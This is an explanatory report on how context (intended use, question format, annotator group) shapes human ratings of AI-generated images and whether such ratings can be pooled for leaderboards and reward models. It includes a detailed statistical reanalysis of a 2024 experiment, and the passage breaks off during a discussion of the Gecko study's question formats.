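# How context changes people's ratings of generated images, and whether ratings from different contexts can be pooled

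## What an image rating records, and what counts as its context

A text-to-image model is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. To evaluate a model, developers and researchers ask people, called annotators, to judge its pictures for a study, a dataset or a public leaderboard. They can also use automatic measures of image quality. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 37 papers and found that many used only automatic measures or described their human evaluation too poorly for anyone to repeat it.

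Annotators' ratings are usually averaged for each image and then for each model. This makes sense if all the annotators judged the same thing. But someone who imagines the image on a slide may be judging something different from someone who imagines it on a phone screen, and then what the average means depends on how many annotators imagined each. Whether this matters in practice depends on what goes into a single rating.

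### Scores and choices

Annotators mostly give their judgements in one of two forms, scores or choices.

An annotator rates an image by picking a number on a fixed scale, often from 1 to 5 (a Likert scale). For example, in *KnowVis* (2026), a test of how well image models handle knowledge about the world, three annotators scored each image for image quality, aesthetics and overall satisfaction, with a written description for each of the five points. They first trained on examples and borderline cases, and they could not see one another's scores. Even so, all three gave the same score in only 57% of cases.

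An annotator making a choice looks at two images side by side and picks the better one. In *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* (2026), fifteen annotators could pick the left image, the right image or a tie. The interface hid which method had produced each image and placed the images left or right at random. When the researchers repeated the comparison on the same pairs without the tie option, the same method again came out ahead.

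Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, point out that even after careful training, people use a scoring scale differently from one another, and one person may use it differently on different days. Choosing between two images avoids this problem because nobody has to decide what a 3 means, but the choice doesn't show whether both images are good or both are bad. Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, note that the result also depends on which other models the researcher picked for comparison, and that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Ten models make 45 pairs, and 66 models make 2,145.

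In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same experts judge the same 150 Chinese paintings both by scoring them and by choosing between them. Rankings built from the choices agreed better across experts, with a Kendall's W of 0.795 against 0.697 for scores (W runs from 0, no agreement between rankings, to 1, identical rankings). But the choices gave only an order in arbitrary units. To convert that order back to a rating scale, the researchers had to anchor it to paintings whose scores the experts agreed on. The size of the gap may differ for casual annotators looking at generated images, but the trade-off between agreement and a meaningful scale probably still applies.

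### What the results are for

One use of image ratings is to compare models. On Arena, a public website for comparing AI systems, a visitor types a prompt, sees the output of two unnamed models and picks the one that "best fits your needs" (Arena, *How It Works*). The models' names appear after the vote. By 3 June 2026, Arena had 5,367,560 votes on 66 text-to-image models, with the leader at 1384 points and the runner-up at 1280 (Arena, 2026). The ranking changes quickly. ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 entered it in late November with 1296 points, more than the runner-up had in June, but placed only eleventh, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Developers publicize their positions, as in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.5 launches at No. 3 on Arena* (2026).

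The other use of ratings is to train models. Records of which image people chose, or of the scores they gave, are called preference data. Developers use them to build a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an image. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical one, a network that takes in an image and its prompt and produces a single number. During training, the researchers adjust the network so that the image people preferred gets the higher number. The finished model can then score new images without more human ratings. Developers use it to pick the best image from a batch, or to train an image generator to produce images that score higher.

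The HPSv3 training set contains 1.17 million comparisons made under different conditions. For one part, 9 to 19 annotators judged each pair, following instructions to consider aesthetics, fit to the prompt and overall coherence. For another, users of Midjourney, a commercial image generator, chose among pictures generated from their own prompts, presumably for their own purposes. Pooling means treating judgements from several contexts as one sample, as Ma and colleagues do here.

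### The five parts of a context

The context of a rating is the set of conditions under which the annotator makes the judgement. It has five parts.

The intended use is the purpose for which the annotator is asked to judge the image. A photograph of a crowded market may suit a slide about street trade but work badly as a phone background, because the icons would be hard to see against it. In *Understanding Subjectivity through the Lens of Motivational Context in Model-Generated Image Satisfaction*, Dutta, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment on intended use, with slides, phone backgrounds and T-shirts as the uses.

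The question format is the form the annotator's answer must take, such as a star rating or a written comment. A diner who gives a restaurant four stars out of five may still write a page of suggestions when asked what could have been better.

Context also includes the information raters are shown. Few people can judge whether a picture of a particular cathedral is accurate if they have never seen the building. Eldesokey and colleagues asked annotators about landmarks, artistic styles and named characters or products in generated images, and 63% of the answers were "unsure". When three reference pictures were shown next to each image, only 2.5% were.

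The other images in view also affect a rating. A holiday snapshot, for example, can look worse next to a professional's photo. The effect can extend over a whole session. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk cite LIVE, a dataset of deliberately damaged images. Its ratings came from seven sessions, each with one kind of damage, such as blur or noise, and the scales from those sessions did not match.

The last part is the group the annotators come from. A picture of "an ordinary breakfast" may look ordinary in Dublin and strange in Hanoi. In *Cross-replication Reliability*, Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021) studied such a case, in which annotators in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur judged the facial expressions in the same videos.

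In practice, several parts of the context change at once. An Arena voter brings their own prompt and purpose, sees two images and picks one. A *KnowVis* annotator uses a rubric and a five-point scale to rate images for a prompt they did not choose. If the two disagreed about a model, nobody could tell from the disagreement alone which part of the context caused it.

### Taking a rating apart

A standard way to keep these influences separate, familiar from the statistical method of analysis of variance, is to write a rating as a sum:

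rating = overall mean + image + annotator + context + (image by context) + (image by annotator) + remaining error

Suppose the overall mean is 3.0 on a five-point scale, and an annotator rates a picture of a lighthouse as a phone background. People generally like the picture (+0.5). This annotator is strict (−0.3), and phone backgrounds get lower ratings than other uses (−0.4). But the lighthouse stands against an empty sky with plenty of room for icons, so the picture does better as a phone background than its general appeal and the lower ratings for phone backgrounds would suggest (+0.6). The annotator dislikes the sea (−0.2). The remaining error is −0.2, so the rating is 3.

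Every term except the overall mean is a departure from an average, so the terms of each kind average to zero. The remaining error includes lapses of attention, rounding to whole numbers and anything else without its own term, such as one person being especially harsh about phone backgrounds. Recovering these terms requires several people to rate the same images in more than one context, because a single rating is not enough to separate them.

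The table shows what may happen to three images between two contexts. The numbers are invented averages on a five-point scale.

| Context and type of change | Image A | Image B | Image C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide (starting point) | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | C, B, A |
| Phone, level shift | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | C, B, A |
| Phone, stretched scale | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | C, B, A |
| Phone, reordering | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | A, C, B |
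| Phone, plain noise | 2.4 | 2.2 | 3.0 | C, A, B in this sample |

A level shift raises or lowers all ratings by the same amount, so their order stays the same. It belongs entirely to the context term. A stretched scale widens the gaps between ratings, here to twice their size, but also preserves their order. A reordering changes which images people rate higher than others. In a small sample, noise can look just like a reordering. A fresh batch of ratings helps distinguish them, because a true reordering will appear again and one caused by noise will tend to disappear.

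Only the image-by-context term can produce a true reordering, meaning a change in the order that an unlimited number of ratings would give. When the same annotators rate two images in the same context, the overall mean, the annotator terms and the context term are the same for both images, so they cancel when one image's average is subtracted from the other's. The image-by-annotator terms and the errors average out towards zero as the number of annotators grows. This leaves the difference between the two image terms plus the difference between the two image-by-context terms. In the reordering row, C leads A by 0.25 on average over slide and phone. The image-by-context terms add 0.75 to that lead on slides and subtract 0.75 from it on phones, which gives the lead of 1.0 and the deficit of 0.5 in the table.

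However, an image-by-context term does not always change the order of the images. The stretched scale also has one, because C gains on a phone and A loses. And if the two contexts draw on different groups of people, tastes shared within a group will become part of the image-by-context term, because averaging over the group's members does not remove them. This is one reason to count the group as part of the context.

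Level shifts are harmless if every image gets the same share of its ratings from each context, but they can reverse a ranking if the shares differ. Suppose every image is rated one point higher as a slide than as a phone background, and image B is better than image A by 0.4 in both uses, so A averages 3.0 on slides and 2.0 on phones, and B averages 3.4 and 2.4. If A gets eight ratings as a slide and two as a phone background, and B gets two and eight, A's overall average is 2.8 and B's is 2.6. A's false advantage is the size of the shift times the difference in shares, 1.0 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.6, which is larger than B's true lead of 0.4.

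The LIVE sessions were an extreme case, because people scored each kind of damage in its own session. Aligning the seven scales required eight further experiments in which people scored some of the images again. Side-by-side choices are less vulnerable to this problem because people see both images in the same context, so a shift that raises or lowers both ratings equally doesn't affect the comparison.

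### Krippendorff's alpha

Before anyone compares contexts, it helps to know how far people agree within one. Inter-annotator agreement is agreement beyond chance among annotators in the same context, and a common measure of it is Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

For scores, disagreement is usually the squared difference between two ratings. For example, two annotators might give image A a 1 and a 2, image B a 3 and a 3, and image C a 5 and a 4. The squared differences are 1, 0 and 1, which average 0.67. The chance level is the average squared difference across all possible pairs of the six scores, regardless of image. Here it is 4, so alpha is 1 − 0.67/4, or 0.83. If the same six scores were paired as 1 and 3, 3 and 5, and 4 and 2, the observed disagreement would also be 4. Alpha would then be 0, which means that two scores for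 the same image are no closer on average than two scores drawn at random from all six. Full agreement gives 1, and systematic disagreement can push alpha below 0.

Alpha also drops when people agree about the order but use the scale differently. If one annotator scores three images 2, 3 and 4 and another scores them 3, 4 and 5, their rankings are identical but alpha is only 0.55. The same is true of cross-context agreement, which is how far judgements of the same images agree between two contexts. If it is measured using squared differences, a shift in the overall level of scores lowers it even when the ranking stays the same.

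Researchers often ask for an alpha of at least 0.6. Wong and colleagues consider a fixed threshold unreasonable for subjective judgements by varied groups of people, and report that agreement in tests of user satisfaction or preference typically lies between 0.3 and 0.5. The 0.72 in *KnowVis* is high by comparison, and its annotators had trained on a detailed rubric. Agreement also depends on how people are asked to rate. In experiments by Eldesokey and colleagues, six annotators scored generated images from 1 to 5 for realism and freedom from flaws, and alpha was 0.39. When the same people instead marked the flawed areas with a brush, and the score was the share of the image they marked, alpha was 0.82. Some of the gain may come from asking an easier question, since a share of pixels is not quite the same quantity as an impression of realism.

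### The Bradley–Terry formula

Choices need a further step before they yield a score for each image or model. The Bradley–Terry model gives every item one score and derives the chance of winning from the difference between two scores:

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one unit gives 0.73. Going the other way, Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk have an example in which one image beats another in 27 of 30 comparisons, a rate of 0.9. In the Bradley–Terry model that corresponds to a lead of 2.2. A third image beats the winner in 23 of 30 comparisons, which adds a lead of about 1.2. The third image should then be 3.4 ahead of the weakest one and beat it 29 times out of 30. In the example it wins all 30. (Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk themselves use an older model by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, with a bell curve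 in place of this formula, and regard the difference as minor.)

Bradley–Terry uses only the differences between scores, so adding five points to every score changes nothing, and a score is meaningful only relative to the other items in the same fit. Arena's rankings use Bradley–Terry, according to its *FAQ*. Reward models commonly use the same formula, with the network's output as the score. For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues modify the formula by giving each image a range of plausible scores instead of a single one, to allow for doubtful choices by annotators.

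None of these versions has a term for context. If most people prefer C to A on a slide and A to C on a phone, as in the reordering row of the table, no single pair of scores for A and C can reproduce both results.

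## Rating the same images for three different uses

The harm from leaving out a context term depends on how much people's ranking of images changes between contexts. Dutta and colleagues, most of them at Google, measured this change in early 2024 in their experiment on presentations, phone backgrounds and T-shirts. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment since. Much therefore depends on nine annotators and six numbers, so it matters how the researchers obtained those numbers.

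### How the experiment worked

The prompts came from PartiPrompts, a public collection of more than 1,600 English prompts on subjects ranging from animals and food to abstract concepts. Many are variations on one idea, such as a giant cobra made of corn, sushi, pancakes or salad. Dutta and colleagues kept one prompt at random from each family of variations, which left 1,338. A text-to-image model, which they describe only as similar to DALL-E and Stable Diffusion, produced four pictures for each prompt.

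Nine annotators from an internal crowdsourcing platform, randomly split into three groups of three, rated the images. An annotator saw a use, a prompt and its four pictures, gave a rating from 1 (very poorly) to 4 (very well), and wrote a reason. Annotators who thought the prompt made no sense for the use could tick a "does not match" box instead. Each annotator took three or four days, or roughly 330 to 450 prompts a day.

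The researchers divided the prompts into three blocks and assigned each group a different use for each block, rotating the uses across groups. Every group therefore worked on all the prompts and all three uses, but nobody rated the same prompt for two uses.

| Prompts | Presentation | Phone background | T-shirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–446 | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
| 447–892 | Group 3 | Group 1 | Group 2 |
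| 893–1,338 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 1 |

The order of the uses also rotated. Group 1 began with presentations, group 2 with T-shirts and group 3 with phone backgrounds. Each use came last for one group, so any tiredness towards the end of the job did not affect just one use. If nobody had ticked the box, there would have been 12,042 ratings, three for each prompt in each use.

Dutta and colleagues don't make clear what one rating covers. They told annotators to rate each image, but they count 1,338 ratings per annotator, which is one per prompt rather than one for each of the prompt's four pictures. If a rating covered the whole set, annotators had to decide for themselves how to score one superb picture among three poor ones. Someone looking for a phone background needs only the superb one. For simplicity, "an image" here means whatever received a single rating.

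### Agreement within a use and between uses

The researchers used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement within each use and between uses. Within a use, they compared each annotator's ratings with the average of the other two annotators' ratings, then averaged the three results. Between two uses, they averaged each image's three ratings in each use and compared the averages. The diagonal cells of the table show the alpha within each use, and the other cells show the alpha between two uses.

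| Alpha | Phone background | Presentation | T-shirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone background | 0.347 | 0.302 | 0.293 |
| Presentation | 0.302 | 0.436 | 0.458 |
| T-shirt | 0.293 | 0.458 | 0.447 |

Annotators agreed with each other least about phone backgrounds, and agreement between uses was also lowest for the two pairs of uses that include phone backgrounds. Dutta and colleagues conclude that phone backgrounds are "especially subjective", though they want further research to confirm it.

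In one passage they report the opposite, that phone backgrounds had the highest alpha and T-shirts the lowest, and they also reverse the order of the pairs. They still draw the conclusion that fits the table, so they presumably just swapped the words "highest" and "lowest". The appendix has a similar slip, listing the pair T-shirt and phone background twice and leaving out phone background and presentation.

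However, a low alpha is weak evidence that a task is subjective. Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023), in *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, point out that an alpha near or below 0.33 can also come from unsuitable guidelines or unqualified annotators. Here, the wording of the tasks may also have affected agreement. According to Dutta and colleagues, annotators judged whether a picture was fit for a slide deck or suitable for a T-shirt, but for phone backgrounds they considered whether they would like to use it themselves. People can agree that a photograph of a lake would suit a phone and still differ on whether they want it on theirs. Some of the low agreement may therefore come from the more personal question rather than the phone context.

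To illustrate the results, the researchers give the ratings for the prompt "a hedgehog".

| Use | Ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Phone background | 1, 3, 2 | 2.00 |
| Presentation | 3, 2, 4 | 3.00 |
| T-shirt | 4, 3, 3 | 3.33 |

Annotators agreed most closely about the hedgehog on the T-shirt, where the average squared difference between two annotators' ratings is 0.67. Agreement was equal for the phone background and the presentation, although the paper describes it as lowest for the phone background. Each of those two sets consists of three consecutive whole numbers, which gives an average squared difference of 2. The average ratings suggest that people like the hedgehog less on a phone, but chance could easily produce a one-point gap between two sets of three ratings, since the standard error of that gap is about 0.8.

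The written reasons do little to explain why ratings differ between uses. Dutta and colleagues sorted them into three themes: image quality, how well the image matches the prompt, and whether the objects or text mentioned in the prompt are present and legible. In their example, three annotators rated an image generated from the prompt "a t-shirt with Carpe Diem written on it" for use as a T-shirt graphic. One gave it a 2 because it was distorted, another a 3 because it matched the prompt, and the third a 1 because the words "Carpe Diem" were missing. All three were rating it for the same use, so the example explains disagreement within a use.

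None of the themes has much to do with what the image is for, and an annotator could give any of these reasons without having a use in mind. The quoted reasons don't mention room for icons, legibility from the back of a lecture hall, or how a picture would print on cotton. They also don't mention that the Carpe Diem prompt asks for a picture of a T-shirt, which would be an odd design to print on one. The researchers had told annotators to rate only suitability for the use, so either some annotators rated general quality instead, or the sorting into themes lost the reasons that were specific to a use. If some annotators did rate general quality, the experiment probably understates how much the use matters to someone actually choosing a phone background.

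### Different uses, different people

The main weakness of the design is that a different group of people rated each image for each use. For example, group 1 rated prompts 1 to 446 for presentations, and group 2 rated them for phone backgrounds. If group 1 happens to like busy, colourful pictures and group 2 prefers plain ones, the ratings will differ between the two uses even if the use has no effect on anyone. Rotating the groups doesn't remove this problem, because in every block the ratings for different uses still come from different groups.

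As a simple control, two groups could have rated the same images for the same use. Their disagreement would show how much two groups of three people differ anyway, and only disagreement beyond that would count as an effect of the use. Alternatively, the same people could have rated each image for all three uses, but they might have remembered their earlier ratings, or exaggerated the differences because the researchers clearly expected some. Leaving a few days between uses would reduce the first problem, but probably not the second.

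Dutta and colleagues analysed only the ratings from 1 to 4, leaving out "does not match" responses, and they don't report how often annotators ticked that box or for which uses. Suppose all three annotators ticked it for a diagram as a phone background, while another three gave the diagram a 4 for a presentation. That would be about as strong an effect of intended use as possible, but the diagram would drop out of the comparison. The exclusions therefore probably make the uses look more alike than they are. The researchers recommend including such cases in future work.

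They also acknowledge that every condition stated a use for the images. This makes it harder to apply the results to existing preference data, much of which comes from people who weren't told what the images were for. Those people may imagine a use of their own or judge the image without any use in mind. The experiment can't show whether their ratings would resemble those for presentations, those for phone backgrounds or neither.

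Dutta and colleagues ask whether the use "significantly" affects ratings, but they report no significance test or confidence intervals. A rough calculation for about 1,338 images gives a 95% interval of about 0.05 either side of a correlation of 0.30. The correlations for the two pairs of uses that include phone backgrounds, 0.293 and 0.302, are therefore indistinguishable, as are the within-use figures for presentations and T-shirts. The correlation between presentation and T-shirt ratings, 0.458, is clearly higher than those for the two phone-background pairs.

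But that interval accounts only for the choice of images. It treats the nine annotators as fixed, though nine other people might have produced a different pattern. Adding more prompts would not reduce this uncertainty. Inel and colleagues recommend checking whether a study has enough annotators by repeatedly drawing some of them at random and measuring how much the agreement varies. They start with three annotators per item and add more until the results are stable. Dutta and colleagues had only three for each image in each use, so they could not add more to see whether their results were stable.

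### Correcting agreement for noise

Even if nobody cared what an image was for, agreement between uses would be well below 1, because an average of three ratings is noisy. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for this, now known as the correction for attenuation:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Here A and B are two sets of measurements of the same items, such as average ratings for two uses. A set's reliability is the correlation we would expect between it and a new set collected under the same conditions. If both reliabilities are 0.5, the observed correlation will be only about 0.5, even if people's underlying opinions are identical in the two uses. Dividing by √(0.5 × 0.5) corrects it to about 1.

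Wong and colleagues apply the same idea to agreement between groups of annotators. Their measure, cross-replication reliability, compares each rating from one group with each rating of the same item from the other group, and corrects for chance agreement. To normalize it, they divide it by the square root of the product of the two groups' internal agreement scores. A normalized value of 1 means that the two groups differ no more than two batches of ratings from the same group would.

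Their study of facial expressions shows why the normalization is useful. Annotators in Mexico City and Budapest hardly agreed on which videos showed awe, with a cross-replication reliability of 0.082. But annotators within each city hardly agreed either, with reliabilities of 0.121 and 0.117. The normalized value is 0.69, so the two groups had fairly similar opinions, though their ratings were very noisy. For contentment, agreement was much better within Mexico City (0.45) and within Kuala Lumpur (0.64), but it was −0.03 between them, or −0.06 after normalization, so each group was fairly consistent but saw contentment in different videos.

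The same calculation with the numbers from Dutta and colleagues gives 0.293 ÷ √(0.447 × 0.347), or 0.74, for T-shirts and phone backgrounds, 0.78 for phone backgrounds and presentations, and 1.04 for presentations and T-shirts. Taken at face value, these results would mean that changing from a presentation to a T-shirt makes no difference to how people rank images, and that changing to a phone background makes a modest difference.

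A correlation above 1 is impossible, though. Spearman's correction can produce one by chance, as Wong and colleagues note, but here there is also a systematic reason. Wong and colleagues compare single ratings with single ratings, both within and between groups. Dutta and colleagues compare one annotator with the average of two within a use, but compare averages of three between uses. Averages of three are less noisy, which raises the correlations between uses relative to those within a use. For presentations and T-shirts, the division would give about 1.43 if the use had no effect, so 1.04 is rather low.

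### A matched comparison

Comparing the figures fairly requires converting the within-use agreement into the agreement expected between two averages of three ratings. The rough calculation below is this report's own, not Dutta and colleagues', and it treats alpha as if it were a correlation.

Suppose that, for a single use, the real differences between images have a variance of 1, and everything else in a rating, such as the annotator's personal taste and lapses of attention, has a variance of s. If this noise is independent between annotators, averaging their ratings partly cancels it. A single rating then has a variance of 1 + s, an average of two has 1 + s/2, and an average of three has 1 + s/3.

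A correlation is the variance that two lists share, divided by the square root of the product of their own variances. One annotator and the average of the other two share only the real differences between images, so:

within-use agreement = 1 ÷ √((1 + s)(1 + s/2))

Setting this equal to 0.347 for phone backgrounds and solving for s gives 2.61, so a single rating contained about 2.6 times as much noise as information about the image. For presentations s is 1.78, and for T-shirts it is 1.70.

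Two averages of three also share a variance of 1, but each has a variance of 1 + s/3. Their expected correlation, which is the reliability that Spearman's formula requires, is:

reliability of an average of three = 1 ÷ (1 + s/3)

This comes to 0.54 for phone backgrounds, 0.63 for presentations and 0.64 for T-shirts. The corrected figure for T-shirts and phone backgrounds is 0.293 ÷ √(0.64 × 0.54), or about 0.50.

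| Pair of uses | Reported alpha | Unmatched correction | Matched correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirt and phone background | 0.293 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Phone background and presentation | 0.302 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Presentation and T-shirt | 0.458 | 1.04 | 0.72 |

The matched figures are considerably lower, and none of them is impossible. If they really were correlations between people's underlying opinions, many pairs of images would change order between the two uses. With scores that follow a bell curve, about one pair in three changes order at a correlation of 0.50, and about one in four at 0.72.

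Unlike a correlation, alpha falls if one list is more spread out than the other, as a list of single ratings is compared with a list of averages. Allowing for this changes the results only slightly, to 0.49, 0.51 and 0.72. The results are also uncertain because Dutta and colleagues describe the ratings as categorical and don't specify how they measured the distance between two of them. The calculation assumes squared differences. A strictly categorical alpha would treat averages of 2.33 and 2.67 as no closer together than 1 and 4, and the correction would not apply to it.

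### Other explanations for the gap

A more serious problem is that a plain level shift between uses would also lower alpha. Write r for the correlation between the two lists and q for the squared shift divided by four times the variance of the image averages. If both lists are equally spread out, then:

alpha = (r − q) ÷ (1 + q)

Suppose the image averages have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, and people rate every image half a point lower as a phone background than for the other two uses. Then q is about 0.13, and an alpha of 0.46 falls to 0.29. This drop is almost exactly the gap between the presentation and T-shirt pair and the two pairs that include phone backgrounds. So a moderate level shift could fully explain why phone backgrounds stand out in the comparisons between uses.

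The original data would make it easy to check for such a shift in average ratings, because over the three blocks all nine annotators rated images for every use and every prompt appeared in every use. But Dutta and colleagues do not report the average rating for any use. The only hint is the hedgehog image, which scored at least a point lower as a phone background, but they picked that image as an illustration.

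Differences in strictness between the three groups could also have lowered all three figures. According to the appendix, the researchers calculated alpha over all the images at once, although a different group rated each block for a given use. If one group is lenient, all its members give their block high ratings, which counts as agreement within that use. When two uses are compared, the ratings of the same block come from two different groups, and any difference in their strictness counts as disagreement.

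For example, suppose one group rates 0.3 points below average, one at the average and one 0.3 points above, and the real differences between images have a variance of 0.30. The average squared offset is 0.06, so the variance that annotators share within a use rises to 0.36. Any two uses pair each group with a different one, and the products of their offsets average −0.03, so the variance that two uses share falls to 0.27. The matched correction would then give 0.27 ÷ 0.36, or 0.75, even though the use had no effect on anyone's ratings. That is close to the 0.72 for presentations and T-shirts.

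With only three people in a group, offsets of that size would not be surprising. However, the rotation makes this kind of strictness affect all three pairs of uses equally. It could explain why agreement between uses is low in general, but not why agreement is lower for the two pairs that include phone backgrounds than for presentation and T-shirt. That difference must come from a level shift, a true reordering or some peculiarity in how these particular groups rated phone backgrounds.

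Even a true reordering of the images would be little evidence about image models, because Dutta and colleagues used a single model and one set of pictures for each prompt. Every comparison between two images was therefore also a comparison between two subjects. People may prefer a hedgehog to a glass of orange juice on a T-shirt and have the opposite preference for a slide about breakfast. Someone who compares two models looks at two pictures of a hedgehog, so any general preference for hedgehogs on T-shirts cancels out. The experiment has no data on whether the use changes which of those two pictures people prefer, which is what matters for leaderboards and for reward models that learn from comparisons between pictures for the same prompt.

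The experiment therefore gives some reason to think that ratings of generated images depend on the intended use, but almost no reason to think that rankings of image models do. Dutta and colleagues draw fairly broad lessons from it, including that training should take context into account and that developers might weight annotators by their consistency. Those proposals may be sensible, but they need better evidence.

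### Later experiments

No experiment with current image models seems to have had people rate the same images for several uses. Models have improved a great deal since early 2024, which could make the intended use matter more or less. If few images have distorted objects or missing words, more of the remaining disagreement between people may be about whether an image suits its purpose. On the other hand, competent images may be good enough for most purposes.

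Lee, Park and Kim (2024) later varied the stated use of a generated image in *How AI's Role Impacts Perceptions of AI Ad Image vs. Artwork*. They showed 281 people an AI-generated fashion image and described it as either an advertising image or an artwork. People were more receptive to using AI for advertising than for art (averages of 4.19 and 3.78). In a second experiment with 285 people, participants also considered AI more appropriate for advertising (4.69 against 4.20).

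These differences are less than half a point, and they reflect whether people accept AI for a purpose rather than how well the picture serves it. Each participant judged only one image, so the experiment also could not detect a reordering. However, it had many more participants than the experiment by Dutta and colleagues and, unlike theirs, included a significance test.

In the second experiment, the effect of intended use also depended on whether Lee and colleagues described the AI as a tool, a partner or a servant. Describing it as a tool improved attitudes towards the artwork, whereas describing it as a partner or servant worked better for the advertisement. An estimate of the effect of intended use may therefore hold only when people are given the same accompanying information.

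The image ratings lack a condition with no stated use, and the closest substitute is a study of text. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) examined vague questions to language models, such as "Is coffee good for you?" People chose between two models' answers, either with no further information or with details about the person asking, such as whether that person has high blood pressure. Three people judged each of 100 examples for each of three pairs of models.

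When the answers stayed the same and only the judges saw the details, the leading model did not change in any of the three pairs. Without the details, Gemini 1.5 Flash won 49% of its comparisons with GPT-4o and lost 40%. With them, it won 51% and lost 41%. The largest change was in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over Llama 3.1 405B, which fell from 21 percentage points to 9. Each figure is based on at most 100 examples, so a change of that size could well be chance.

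The results were different when the language models were also given the details and could adapt their answers. GPT-4o then beat Gemini 1.5 Flash by 53% to 33%, and the leader changed in one of the other two pairs as well. Something similar may be true of images. The generator in the experiment by Dutta and colleagues was given no information about phones or T-shirts, but someone who wants a phone background can ask for one. If so, the intended use might change the ranking of image models mainly because some adapt to it better, and less because people judge the same pictures differently.

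The comparison has limits beyond the difference between text and images. Each question in the study had its own details, so the win rates are averages over many different contexts, and changes in individual choices could have cancelled out. The details also seem to affect automated judges far more than people. When Malaviya and colleagues had language models judge a larger set of questions, the details alone were enough to change the leader in all three pairs. An experiment on intended use that replaced annotators with AI models might therefore greatly overstate the effect on people.

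More recent studies of image models often state a use but keep it fixed. *ServImage* (2026) used 16 image models to produce about 33,000 images for real commercial jobs. Two trained annotators independently decided whether each image would earn payment under the original contract. The intended use is very concrete, but each image has only one client, so the study can't show whether another client would have ranked the images differently.

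In *TASTE* (2026), professional designers compared pictures from four recent models, including GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana 2, on nine criteria such as mood, typography and colour harmony. Each criterion had its own set of 80 prompts, so if the models rank differently on typography than on mood, the reason could be the criterion or the prompts. The study by Dutta and colleagues similarly confounds uses with groups, but in *TASTE* the images change along with the question.

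Some researchers deliberately make ratings depend on context through their instructions. *KnowVis* instructs annotators that factual errors can dominate overall satisfaction in knowledge-heavy tasks, while good looks may partly make up for minor errors in open-ended ones. If satisfaction ratings differ between the two kinds of task, that is partly because annotators followed these instructions.

*AesCanvas* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents 301 cases in which an image must suit a stated purpose and audience. In one illustration, a mourning dress is elegant enough for a festive evening but plainly wrong for the occasion. The researchers compared ten earlier collections of aesthetic judgements and found that none assessed whether an image suits its use. Their own cases don't show people judging the same image differently for different uses, because the correct answers come from four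 researchers and each image generally appears in a single scenario. A follow-up with 36 pairs kept the scenario the same and changed the picture, whereas an experiment on intended use needs to keep the picture the same and change the scenario.

The cases do show that general attractiveness is a poor guide to suitability, at least for AI judges. Hu and colleagues tested four models built to assess aesthetics. The correct answer was yes in 38% of the two-way cases, but these models approved between 59% and 77% of the images. None of them got more than 30% of all cases right, compared with 92% for Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model. The researchers kept only cases in which attractiveness was not enough to settle the answer, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often attractiveness and suitability conflict in ordinary use.

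The same caution applies to *DyCoRM* (2026), a project on reward models that can judge by different criteria. Its benchmark favours pairs of images whose ranking changes with the criterion, for instance because one picture is prettier and the other follows the prompt more closely. Such pairs clearly exist, but the benchmark doesn't show how common they are, because the researchers sought them out. The researchers recommend reporting what share of the pairs reverse. Measuring the same share across intended uses, with two models' pictures for each prompt, would supply the data that the 2024 experiment lacks.

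## How the question format and an "AI-generated" label change ratings

Dutta and colleagues used one image model and one question, so they could not show whether changing the context changes how models rank. *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) varied the question and had people judge images from four models, so its results can be used to test this.

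### Four ways to ask whether an image matches its prompt

The four models were Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, Muse and Imagen, all since superseded. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, gave each model about 2,000 prompts. Forty annotators spent 2,675 hours on the images and gave about 108,000 answers. They answered in four formats, all of which asked how well an image matched its prompt, not how attractive it was.

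In the first format, annotators rated how well the image matched the prompt on a five-point Likert scale. In the second, they marked each word in the prompt that the image didn't match. In the third, they answered questions that software had generated from the prompt, such as whether there is a dog in the picture. In the fourth, they saw images from two models side by side and chose the better match. Annotators could answer "unsure" in every format.

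The same fault can lower an image's score more in one format than in another. Suppose the prompt is "a red fox in a green coat reading a newspaper", and the picture has everything except the newspaper. An annotator marking individual words would mark "reading" and "newspaper" as wrong, which leaves 8 words out of 10, or 0.8. Six questions about the fox, the coat, their colours, the newspaper and the reading would give 4 out of 6, or 0.67. On a five-point scale, the annotator has to decide how much the missing newspaper matters and might choose 3, or 0.6. In a side-by-side comparison, the picture would probably lose to any that included the newspaper, but the result would not show by how much.

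About half of the prompts came from existing collections. The table shows the average scores for those prompts in the three formats where people rate one image at a time.

| Model | Five-point scale | Word by word | Question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Muse | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| SDXL | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

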